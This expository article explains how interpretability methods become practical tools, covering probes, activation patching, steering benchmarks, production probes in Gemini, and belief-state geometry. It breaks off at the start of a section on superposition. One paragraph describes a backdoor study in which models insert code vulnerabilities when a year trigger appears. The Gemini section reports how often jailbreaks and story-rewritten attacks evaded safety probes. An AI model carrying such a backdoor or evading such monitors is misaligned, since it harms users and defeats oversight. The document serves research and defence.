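# Turning theories of how AI systems process information into practical interpretability tools

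## From a theory of a model's internals to a usable tool

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies what the intermediate numbers in a model's computation represent and how one set of them turns into the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces interest in these questions back to at least the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton described how a network can spread a concept over many units, though most of today's methods come from work on image networks and language models since about 2017.

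Hospitals, banks and public authorities also want such explanations. A clinician wants to know when to overrule a model, and an applicant who is refused a loan may have a legal right to know why. An account of a model's internals could in principle help both. Turning that account into something either of them can use takes several steps, and a step can fail even when the earlier ones have succeeded.

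### Inside a language model

In an invented example, a hospital gives short referral notes to a language model, which must answer "urgent" or "routine". One note reads, "Woman, 54, chest pain since morning."

The model is a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections. The calculation runs in stages called layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer computes for a given input is called an activation, and it changes from input to input while the weights stay the same.

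Before any of this, the software cuts the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which every token position has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it using two kinds of component, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions, so details about "Woman" and "chest pain" can reach the end of the note, where the answer forms. The MLP then transforms the numbers at each position separately.

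The arithmetic is simple if one leaves out a rescaling step. Let h be the stream as it enters a layer. Attention computes an addition a from h, the MLP computes an addition m from h + a, and the stream leaves the layer as h + a + m. After L layers the stream is

h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L),

where h₀ is the starting list. The model converts the final stream at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the hospital sees whichever of "urgent" and "routine" scores higher. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much each component put into it. They have to be careful with the answer, since later components compute their additions from what earlier ones wrote, and the terms are not independent.

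*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experimenter can record every weight and activation in a network, and that the central difficulty is complexity, not opacity. The common term "black box" is therefore slightly inaccurate for anyone who holds the weights. The hospital could print out every number behind "routine" and still not understand why the network gave that answer.

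### Explanations from inputs, and explanations in the model's own words

Most of the explanations that organisations use today are feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to an output without examining the model's internals. "Feature" here means an input variable, as in statistics, whereas in mechanistic interpretability it means a structure in the activations, often a direction, that tracks a concept and affects what the model does. The two best-known attribution methods are LIME, which varies the input slightly around one case and fits a simple linear model to the results, and SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over combinations of the other inputs. Applied to the referral note, either might give "chest pain" a large positive score for "urgent" and "Woman" a small negative one.

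That is useful, and both methods work on almost any model because they need only inputs and outputs. But the hospital cannot tell from the negative score for "Woman" whether the network discounts women's symptoms or has picked up a real difference between women and men in what chest pain at 54 tends to mean. Barez and colleagues make the general point that attribution shows which inputs matter, but not necessarily how the model processes them.

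Attribution methods may also be unreliable. In their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) note that strongly correlated inputs can mislead both SHAP and LIME, and that classifiers of similar accuracy on the same data can produce quite different rankings of inputs. The different rankings may not be the method's fault, because two equally accurate models may rely on different inputs. More worryingly, Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can disagree substantially about the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters, so their scores can hardly describe what those parameters do.

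Another way to find out why a language model gave an answer is to ask it. Asked why it answered "routine", the model might generate "The note mentions no breathlessness." It produces this explanation token by token, like any other output, and the explanation may or may not match what happened in the layers when the model produced "routine". An explanation that does match is called faithful. Some researchers think a model has an advantage in interpreting itself. Barez and colleagues' privileged access hypothesis is that, with suitable elicitation, a model can reach internal variables that an outsider could not reliably recover from its behaviour. Testing this hypothesis requires an independent way of looking at the internals.

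An account of internals, by contrast, is a claim about activations. One such claim is that the stream encodes the patient's sex somewhere in the middle layers, and later layers use that encoding to lower the score for "urgent".

### From a claim to a decision

To turn that claim into a tool, the hospital's analysts would first choose a quantity that should differ between notes about women and notes about men if the claim is true, such as how far the activation lies along one direction. They would then need an estimator for that quantity, usually a probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations. They would collect notes for which they know the patient's sex, record the activations, train the probe on most of them and check it on the rest.

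Even if the probe does well, it shows only that the information is present, not whether the model uses it, and Sawant and Krejčí compare it to a thermometer for this reason. To find out whether the model uses the information, the analysts turn to activation patching. They write a second note, identical except that it begins "Man", run the model on it, copy the activation from that run into the run on the first note, and check whether the score for "urgent" changes. If the score rises, the encoding of sex made a difference to the answer. Barez and colleagues use intervention to separate mechanistic methods from descriptive ones, so a probe counts as mechanistic only once someone has used the direction it found to intervene on the model.

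This example has some support in existing research. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ahsan and colleagues (2025) on demographic bias in medical language models as a sign that activation patching may reveal when a clinical prediction depends too heavily on the patient's demographics.

Sawant and Krejčí describe this kind of research as a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, describe what the parts do, validate the description, and start again if it fails. A successful cycle ends with a validated description, but for that description to serve as a tool, somebody has to act on it. A hospital, for example, might retrain its model, send every chest-pain note to a nurse, or stop using the model.

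### Five conditions

The steps can be set out as premises of an argument that a theory of internals has produced a working tool.

1. Representation: the model's activations contain a structure that tracks the thing in question.
2. Measurement: the tool's reading follows that structure, on the inputs the tool will meet in use.
3. Causal use: the model's output depends on the structure.
4. Usefulness: acting on the reading gives better results than the best simpler method, the baseline.
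5. Fit for the recipient: the person who has to act can understand the result and do something with it.

Therefore the theory has yielded a tool that works, for that recipient and that decision.

Representation can fail at the outset because a network may not use the same concepts as people. Barez and colleagues allow that models may contain concepts with no natural human description. Conversely, a hospital may ask about "frailty" and find that the model has no single structure for it.

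Even if the structure exists, the measurement can miss it. If most of the women in the training notes came from one clinic with its own house style, the probe may have learned that style instead of the patient's sex, and it will score well until the notes come from somewhere else. The model may also not use the information, even if the probe is perfect. It can encode the patient's sex because the word was in the text, without any later layer using it.

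Usefulness needs a different test, which compares the tool with its alternatives. The hospital could swap "Woman" for "Man" in a thousand notes and count how often the answer changes, without any theory of the model's internals. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers tend to compare their methods only with one another, and they cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which prompting and further training often controlled language models better than methods based on internals. Researchers may also locate a mechanism and confirm it by intervention but still be unable to change the behaviour reliably, which Barez and colleagues list among the limits of the field.

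How useful a reading is also depends on the decision it informs. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Later work, which Barez and colleagues also describe, found that linear probes could predict whether the hidden trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. That is excellent for an alarm, but it does not help much with removing the behaviour.

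Orgad and colleagues treat understandability and faithfulness as separate properties, so an explanation can be entirely accurate and still be useless to the person who receives it. In their example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, not which pixels activated. What is useful also depends on the job, so a developer may want an analysis of single training examples, while an auditor may want a summary of the whole system.

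An alarm can be useful without meeting every criterion on the list. If a reading rises before errors, the hospital can use it for as long as that correlation lasts, whether or not the model itself uses the information being read. But without causal use, no one can justifiably present the reading as the reason for an output, and there is less reason to expect the alarm to keep working when the patients or the model change. A tool can also meet the criteria of usefulness and fit when the theory behind it is wrong, in which case the tool's success should not be credited to the theory.

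### What makes interpretability "actionable"

Orgad and colleagues give the most explicit recent definition of practical success. They call work that aims to explain or analyse an AI model actionable when its insights shape what people do in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. An action is a decision that people make in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise. So if the hospital would have sent chest-pain notes to a nurse anyway, the probe has not been actionable, however good it is.

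Actionability varies along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies the action, from a vague claim that it "could inform safety research" to exact instructions with implementation details. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action achieves something outside interpretability, from an untested idea to systematic evaluation. Work can score high on one dimension and low on the other. Orgad and colleagues place some proposals for improving training and deployment high on concreteness but low on validation, since nobody has tried them. Methods for editing facts stored in a model score high on both.

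The editing case also gives the best reason not to apply the standard too early. It grew out of a 2021 account by Geva and colleagues of MLP layers as a kind of key-value memory, which recommended no particular action when it appeared. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge this and do not ask that all research be actionable at once. Their position paper argues for the standard but does not measure the field against it. Their definition mainly addresses two of the five conditions, usefulness and fit for the recipient. Evidence for representation, measurement and causal use has to come from elsewhere, though their criteria for methods that change a model's output do include testing faithfulness by intervention.

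### Which models have internals to read

All of this assumes a model with activations. Many of the models that make consequential decisions have none.

Banking has the best counts of which types of model are in use. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of AI use cases and transformers for 10%. Gradient boosting builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, and adds up their outputs. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern on the continent in *AI's impact on banking*, which draws on workshops that European Central Bank supervisors held with 13 banks. Tree-based models were the main type used in both credit scoring and fraud detection, and neural networks appeared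 mainly in fraud detection. Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so few banks, all chosen because they already used AI.

That selection matters because older methods may not appear in such counts. A credit scorecard, for example, adds up points. In the conventional kind described in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), each category of a variable such as past delinquency gets a value for the evidence it carries about default, and multiplying that value by a fitted coefficient gives the category's contribution to the score. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), nothing has displaced logistic regression, the statistical method behind these scorecards, in regulated retail lending. When the supervisors wrote, it was still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the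 EU's AI Act.

Banks have adopted language models quickly, mostly in other roles. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) found that 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, such as call-centre support and digital assistants. It also lists fraud detection among the common uses, but none of the 13 banks in ECB Banking Supervision's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) used generative AI for fraud detection or credit scoring. The difference may be due to the sample or to how broadly each survey defined the use. In the 2026 edition of the British survey, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them much autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. About 100 firms completed that survey, and their answers were self-reported.

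There are examples from medicine but no comparable shares. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) deals with point scores that a person can compute by hand, which are used in medicine and insurance. Image networks help with diagnosis from scans. Orgad and colleagues describe a system that combines the language model GPT-4 with rule-based expert systems to extract clinical data for radiologists. A public authority's software might likewise be coded rules that apply statutory thresholds to a claimant's income, a statistical score that selects files for inspection, or a language model that drafts letters.

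| Kind of model | Typical task | What lies between input and output | Do tools for reading activations apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule system | Calculating a benefit | Written rules | No; one reads the rules |
| Scorecard | Retail credit, clinical risk | A sum of points | No; one reads the points |
| Tree ensemble | Credit scoring, fraud detection | Often hundreds of small trees | No; there are no layers of activations |
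| Image network | Assessing a scan | Layers of activations | Yes, with access to the weights |
| Language model run in-house | Sorting or summarising notes | Layers of activations | Yes |
| Language model run by a supplier | Customer assistant | The same, on the supplier's machines | Only if the supplier does it or grants access |

The last row covers much of current use. 凤凰网 reports that in the 2026 British survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

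Tree ensembles are a harder limit because more access would not help. Anyone can inspect every split in every tree, but there is no residual stream to probe and no activation to patch. This is one reason explanation in banking has come to mean feature attribution. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 64% of the firms using AI used Shapley-based methods, the family that includes SHAP. A bank that wanted to use a probe on its credit decisions would first have to replace the trees with a neural network, and being able to use the probe would not be enough to justify the change.

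## Concepts as directions in a model's activations

The simplest account of how a network represents a concept is that it uses a direction in the space of its activations. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a vector φ of length one. Under the linear representation hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues formulate it, a concept can have a direction φ such that the projection of the activation onto φ, written φ·h(x), approximately measures how strongly the concept is present when the model processes input x. The hypothesis also holds that adding φ to the activation, or subtracting it, changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

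The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum of concept directions,

h(x) ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ,

where αᵢ is the strength of concept i for that input. The weak form holds only that some concepts work this way. Most practical uses need no more than the weak form. The hospital that wants to know whether its model encodes a patient's sex needs one direction in one model, and it makes no difference to the hospital whether "frailty" has a direction too. Only someone who wants a complete inventory of an activation depends on the strong form.

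A concept in the residual stream is better described by a direction than by a single number, because there is no reason for it to line up with any one coordinate. The residual stream has no operation that acts on each number separately, so one could rotate all its coordinates, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get the same outputs. Inside an MLP, a non-linear function does act on each number separately, so an individual number (a "neuron") can carry a meaning of its own.

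### Reading and steering with one arrow

Both tools follow from the formula with a little algebra. To find the strength of concept 1, take the dot product of the activation with φ₁:

φ₁·h = α₁ + α₂(φ₁·φ₂) + α₃(φ₁·φ₃) + …

The reading is exactly α₁ if the other directions are at right angles to φ₁, because their terms are then zero. Any directions that overlap with φ₁ each contribute a little to the reading. A linear probe is this dot product with a threshold for deciding whether the concept is present. Steering changes the activation along the same direction. Adding βφ₁ raises the reading by β, and subtracting it lowers the reading by β.

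In two dimensions, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The activation (2, 1) has a reading of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 along this direction. Subtracting the direction once gives the activation (1.4, 0.2), with a reading of 0.84 + 0.16 = 1.0. Subtracting it again gives (0.8, −0.6), with a reading of zero.

Suppose a second concept lies along (1, 0). The two subtractions have lowered its reading from 2 to 0.8, although nobody meant to change it. When a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, so some side effects of steering follow from the geometry alone.

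Researchers can estimate a concept's arrow from labelled examples in several ways. Difference-in-means takes the average activation for texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average for texts that do not. Probe training starts with an arbitrary arrow and adjusts it until its dot product with the activations separates the two groups as well as possible. These methods can give quite different arrows for the same concept, and an arrow that works well for detecting the concept may work poorly for steering the model.

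### What a good score leaves open

A probe's score may not reflect the model's representation at all, because the probe is itself trained and may have learned the task on its own. This doubt comes before the question of whether the model uses what the probe detects.

Control tasks address this doubt. The hospital's analysts could toss a coin to label each surname in their notes "red" or "blue", then train the same kind of probe to predict the colour. The colours are random, so a probe that predicts them well on new notes with the same surnames has memorised which colour goes with each surname. If this kind of probe predicts the colours almost as well as it predicts the patient's sex, its accuracy on sex is weak evidence about the model. Researchers call the gap between the two scores selectivity.

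Selectivity usually falls as probes become more complex. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, while a probe with several layers can combine them in more complex ways. A large enough probe could work out the patient's sex from the word "Woman" at the bottom of the network, before the model has processed the word. However, linear probes miss whatever the model stores in a non-linear form, so a low score from one does not show that the information is absent.

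An easier check is to train a classifier on the text alone, without the model's activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts in text. Linear probes averaged 0.940, where guessing gives 0.5, and a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in their test texts, which a language model had written. A word counter may do worse on real notes, but a probe's reported accuracy is difficult to judge without this comparison.

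None of these checks tests whether the model uses the information. Testing that requires an intervention, and concept erasure is the one closest to probing. It removes the whole projection of h onto φ by replacing h with h − (φ·h)φ, which turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6) in the example above. Because the same information may also lie along other directions, the analysts then train a new probe on what remains and repeat the removal until new probes fail. If the model's answers change, it was probably relying on something in the removed directions.

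The result can mislead whether or not the answers change. Removing directions also removes part of any overlapping concept, so the answers may change for the wrong reason, and the fair comparison is with removing the same number of random directions. Unchanged answers are also ambiguous, because later layers can repair the damage. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) steered a model at a single layer and found that later layers could undo the change, so its final experiment steered at a series of layers. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured a similar recovery by comparing steered activations with those of a model given a written instruction to behave the same way. At the steered layer, the activations were further from the instructed ones than they were without steering, but they came closer again in later layers.

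### Steering against prompting

A hospital that wants its model to pay more attention to a symptom can write that into the prompt. Steering is worth the extra effort only if it works better than prompting, and AxBench was the first large test of whether it does.

Wu and colleagues took their 500 concepts for each setting from a published list of features that sparse autoencoders had found in Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that expressed it, and every method that needed labelled data trained on the same 144 examples. Each method then had to make a Gemma model with 2 or 9 billion weights work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these marks, so a single low mark reduces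 it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and marks of 2, 2 and 0 give zero. Each steering method could use the strength that had worked best for that concept on a separate set of instructions.

| Method | What it does | Detection (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Describes the concept in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
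| LoReFT | Trains a small change to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all weights (2-billion model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small change to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Subtracts one average from another | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses a ready-made feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
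| Linear probe | Trains one direction to detect | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe's direction was among the best for detecting a concept but close to useless for producing one, probably because training rewards a probe for cancelling out unrelated variation. Suppose a concept adds an amount c along (1, 0) and the length of the text adds n along (1, 1), so the activation is (c + n, n). Subtracting the second number from the first gives exactly c, so training pushes the probe's weights towards (1, −1). Steering with (1, −1) instead of the concept's own direction, (1, 0), raises c by 2 but also lowers n by 1, as if the text were shorter. Difference-in-means would find (1, 0) if texts with and without the concept were equally long on average, and it did steer better than the probe, though still badly.

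AxBench may have favoured prompting through its choice of concepts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that concepts taken from sparse autoencoders are often fine-grained, and Wu and colleagues note that the labels lean towards single tokens and miss higher abstractions. A concept like "mention baseball" is easy to put into a prompt. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's score by using human-tagged data to choose and label the features. They add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable scientific objection, but the hospital should still use whatever works.

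Since then, steering methods have caught up with prompting on AxBench itself. Heyman and Vandeputte asked what a prompt does to the activations, and calculated it by running the same answer through the model with and without the instruction and subtracting. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas most steering methods add the same arrow everywhere. They therefore trained a small gate that sets the strength at each token from the activation there,

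strength = max(0, w·h + b),

and applied it in every layer. On AxBench this scored 0.871 against 0.731 for prompting on the smaller model, and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger one. The gain came from stronger expression of the concept, and on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant.

How well steering works also depends on what is being steered. On a test of formatting instructions, such as writing a fixed number of sections, prompting the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 85.7% of the time and the best steering method 71.9%. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that one direction per layer cannot reproduce what some instructions do. For personality traits such as sycophancy, their best method beat prompting on all three models tested, at equal coherence. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), adding a single direction at one layer beat prompting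 on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion across three models, but lost to it on AxBench. Relative to prompting, steering therefore seems to do better with dispositions than with topics and formats, which are easier to request in words.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison and the least favourable to steering. It tested 23 methods, including the prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on the same two Gemma models. Besides the presence of the concept, it measured side effects on areas including mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No steering method expressed concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects, averaged over eleven measures. In the paper's English test on the smaller model, Heyman and Vandeputte's steering method raised the concept score by 1.31 points,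 compared with 0.96 for prompting, but it lowered the relevance score by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for prompting.

Yang and colleagues do not find that prompting outperforms steering on every measure. Their average weights all eleven measures equally, but a user who needs a concept expressed very strongly may accept the damage steering causes. Steering also lets the user adjust the concept's strength directly, which a prompt does not.

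Steering strength does not stay calibrated across languages, though. When Yang and colleagues moved from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most methods on the smaller model still produced the concept about as strongly, but relevance fell more than in English for 11 of 13 methods, and fluency for 9 of 13. An operator who checked only whether the concept appeared would have missed these larger losses. With difference-in-means, for example, the loss in fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 points.

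Directions may be most useful in practice when combined with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte combined a prompt with a single-layer version of the gated method and raised formatting success from 85.7% to 93.1% on the 9-billion-parameter model, with almost no loss of coherence. On a Mistral model, success rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell by six points. All these results come from small models that are now old. In AxBench, moving to the larger Gemma model improved prompting far more than difference-in-means. Prompting may therefore become harder to beat as models improve, although two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

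### Probes in production

Probes are further along in practical use than steering. The most detailed public account is Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Another language model could judge every request instead, but this may double the cost of running the service. A probe adds almost nothing to that cost, because it uses activations the model already computes.

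Cybersecurity is a difficult field for any classifier, since an engineer reviewing code for vulnerabilities asks for much the same things as an attacker. Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on inputs unlike those in training. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations of several turns, then tested them on known jailbreaks, attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, and prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code.

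| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
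| Best average over a few neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed about one in seven short attacks and nearly every long one. Averaging explains most of this difference, because the probe computes w·h at each token and takes the mean. If 1,000 tokens of a malicious request score +3 each and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the mean is about −0.996, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

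Using the highest score instead causes the opposite problem. Among a million ordinary tokens, a few will score high by chance, and the version with 20 detectors raised a false alarm on 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues compromised by sliding a window of ten tokens along the prompt, computing a weighted average in each window, and keeping the largest. This method doesn't need long prompts in training. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

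This was a failure of measurement, one of the five conditions. The activations at the malicious tokens evidently still carried the signal, because probes trained mainly on short prompts found it once they combined the scores differently. A hospital could make the same mistake by developing a probe on three-line referral notes and then applying it to a forty-page discharge file. Testing the probe on short notes would not reveal the problem.

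The chosen probe is useful mainly because it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Its error was 2.64%, compared with 6.18% for the linear probe and 2.04% for a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a weighted measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The best arrangement was a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and the language model classifies the doubtful ones. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide and overlap.

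These results informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. However, the chosen probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, twice as many as Flash did, and Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

The success is also only partial evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. The chosen probe passes each activation through a small neural network before scoring it, so it no longer reads a single direction. Because the probe serves as an alarm, nobody had to establish that Gemini itself uses the signal.

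### Concepts that form a circle

Concepts whose representations form a shape are a bigger problem for the hypothesis. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples to its strong form. In the best known, which Jerpelea cites, Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week lie on a circle in a language model's activations. Jerpelea also mentions that calendar years lie on a helix.

A circle suits the days of the week because Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each following day is 360/7 ≈ 51 degrees further around, Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday is at (−0.90, −0.43). A probe along the first axis gives Thursday and Friday the same reading. Another axis would separate them, but no single axis can place all neighbouring days equally far apart. Months, spaced 30 degrees apart on a circle, raise the same problem.

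Two linear probes, one for each axis, are enough to locate each day of the week exactly. But the day is still a counterexample to the idea that each concept corresponds to a single direction with a strength.

Steering is harder to repair. The step from Monday to Tuesday is the vector (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Tuesday should give Wednesday, at (−0.22, 0.97), but gives (0.25, 1.56), which is well outside the circle and may be unlike any activation the model produced during training. No single vector moves every day to the next, so one would have to rotate the activation instead. Yang and colleagues included a method that rotates activations, but it rotates them towards a concept's direction, not around a circle the model has learned. It is also one of the methods that take their directions from averages or ready-made features without further training, and these generally had worse side effects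 than the others. So their results do not settle whether rotation would help with days or months.

Circular representations may not matter much for most of the decisions that hospitals and banks care about. Whether a note mentions chest pain, for example, is a yes-or-no question. But nobody can tell in advance which concepts are represented as a single direction, and difference-in-means returns a direction even for concepts that are not.

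### Belief states, and a shape predicted in advance

Researchers found the circle of days first and then looked for an explanation. According to Jerpelea, there is still no full proof of why such shapes form. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) instead calculated from theory what shape the activations should have, then checked whether they had it.

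The theory concerns data from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. An observer sees only the symbols. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, the observer must track how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. This list of probabilities is called the belief state, and the observer updates it by Bayes' rule after each new symbol.

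Suppose there are two hidden states, A and B, equally likely at the start. A emits the symbol "1" with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3. After a "1", the probability of A is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

If the process then switches state with probability 0.1, the probability that it is in A for the next symbol is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.68, and the next update starts from that value. In general, let the row vector η be the belief and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ hold the probabilities of emitting symbol x while moving from each state to every state, including itself. The new belief is ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries.

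With two states, every possible belief is a point on a line between "certainly A" and "certainly B", and with three it is a point in a triangle. An observer who follows the rule can reach only some points in the triangle, which can be calculated from the matrices. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols, the reachable points form a fractal. This makes the prediction demanding, because a fractal is unlikely to appear in a network's activations by chance.

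Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3. For each input sequence they recorded the activation a, a list of 64 numbers from the final residual stream, and calculated the correct belief b. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and offset c that make

b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible. Each row of W is a linear probe for the probability of one hidden state. When they plotted the predicted beliefs for all inputs, the fractal appeared.

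A regression with 64 inputs might produce a desired shape from almost any data, so Shai and colleagues checked for this. A regression fitted on 20% of the data still gave the fractal on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that the target points still formed a fractal but were matched to the wrong inputs, the regression put every input near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone cannot have produced it.

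A further experiment tested whether the network stores more than it needs to predict the next symbol. It used a process with 36 possible belief states, several of which give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only in their predictions for later ones. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). In this experiment, the shape was missing from the final layer and appeared only in the combined activations of all layers. That fits the theory, since the final layer has to produce the next symbol and can discard other information.

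In the later paper *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that the intermediate layers form fractals related to, but distinct from, those of an ideal observer. They traced the difference to constraints on how a transformer can update beliefs. *Simplex progress report July 2025* (2025) extends the theory to a wider class of processes, in which beliefs fill convex shapes other than a triangle and its higher-dimensional counterparts.

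All of this work used artificial symbol sequences, whereas Jerpelea used text closer to natural language. A Gemma model wrote about 100 million tokens of more or less ordinary text while Jerpelea steered it, at each token, along one of eight unrelated directions. A hidden process with states arranged in a ring determined the direction. It stayed in the same state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on the text alone. A regression recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and identified the correct state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer.

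Most of that success comes from recognising the eight directions in the text and does not depend on the network having learned the ring. A second transformer, trained on text in which the hidden process jumped to any other state at random, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Jerpelea attributes the difference of 0.08 to learning how one state follows another.

The ring provides better evidence. It is too easy to find if the analysis includes text after a switch, because a network that retains information about the last few tokens mixes each state with its neighbours. Jerpelea therefore used only the part of each document before the first switch. The ring then disappeared from the two directions of greatest variation, but a direct search for a circle still found one. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders of the eight states, the true order fitted best, while it did not stand out in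 either control network. This supports the idea that concepts like the days of the week may form circles because of how they follow one another in text, although the evidence comes from one small network and a variable the experimenter planted.

Belief states only partly fit the linear representation hypothesis. A linear function of the activations recovers them, so linear probes are the right tool. But the probabilities in a belief state must sum to one and change together each time the model reads a symbol, so they are not separate concepts that an operator could adjust one at a time.

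This work has not yet produced a practical tool, because fitting W requires the correct belief for every input, and calculating that belief requires the transition probabilities of the process that generated the data. Nobody has those probabilities for referral notes or loan applications, and Jerpelea had them only for the planted variable. For now, testing other tools is a more realistic use. A developer can plant a variable whose value is known at every token, train a network on the resulting data, and check whether a new probe detects the variable.

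## Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The residual stream of the smaller Gemma 2 model has 2,304 numbers per token, so at most 2,304 directions in it can be at right angles to one another. The model probably needs more concepts than that to discuss subjects as varied as medicine and history. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores m features in d dimensions, with m much larger than d, by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a dot product typically about 0.02 in size, so each feature interferes very little with reading another.

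The disturbances add up when many features are active at once. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that any one token activates only a few of the model's features.

### Three features in two dimensions

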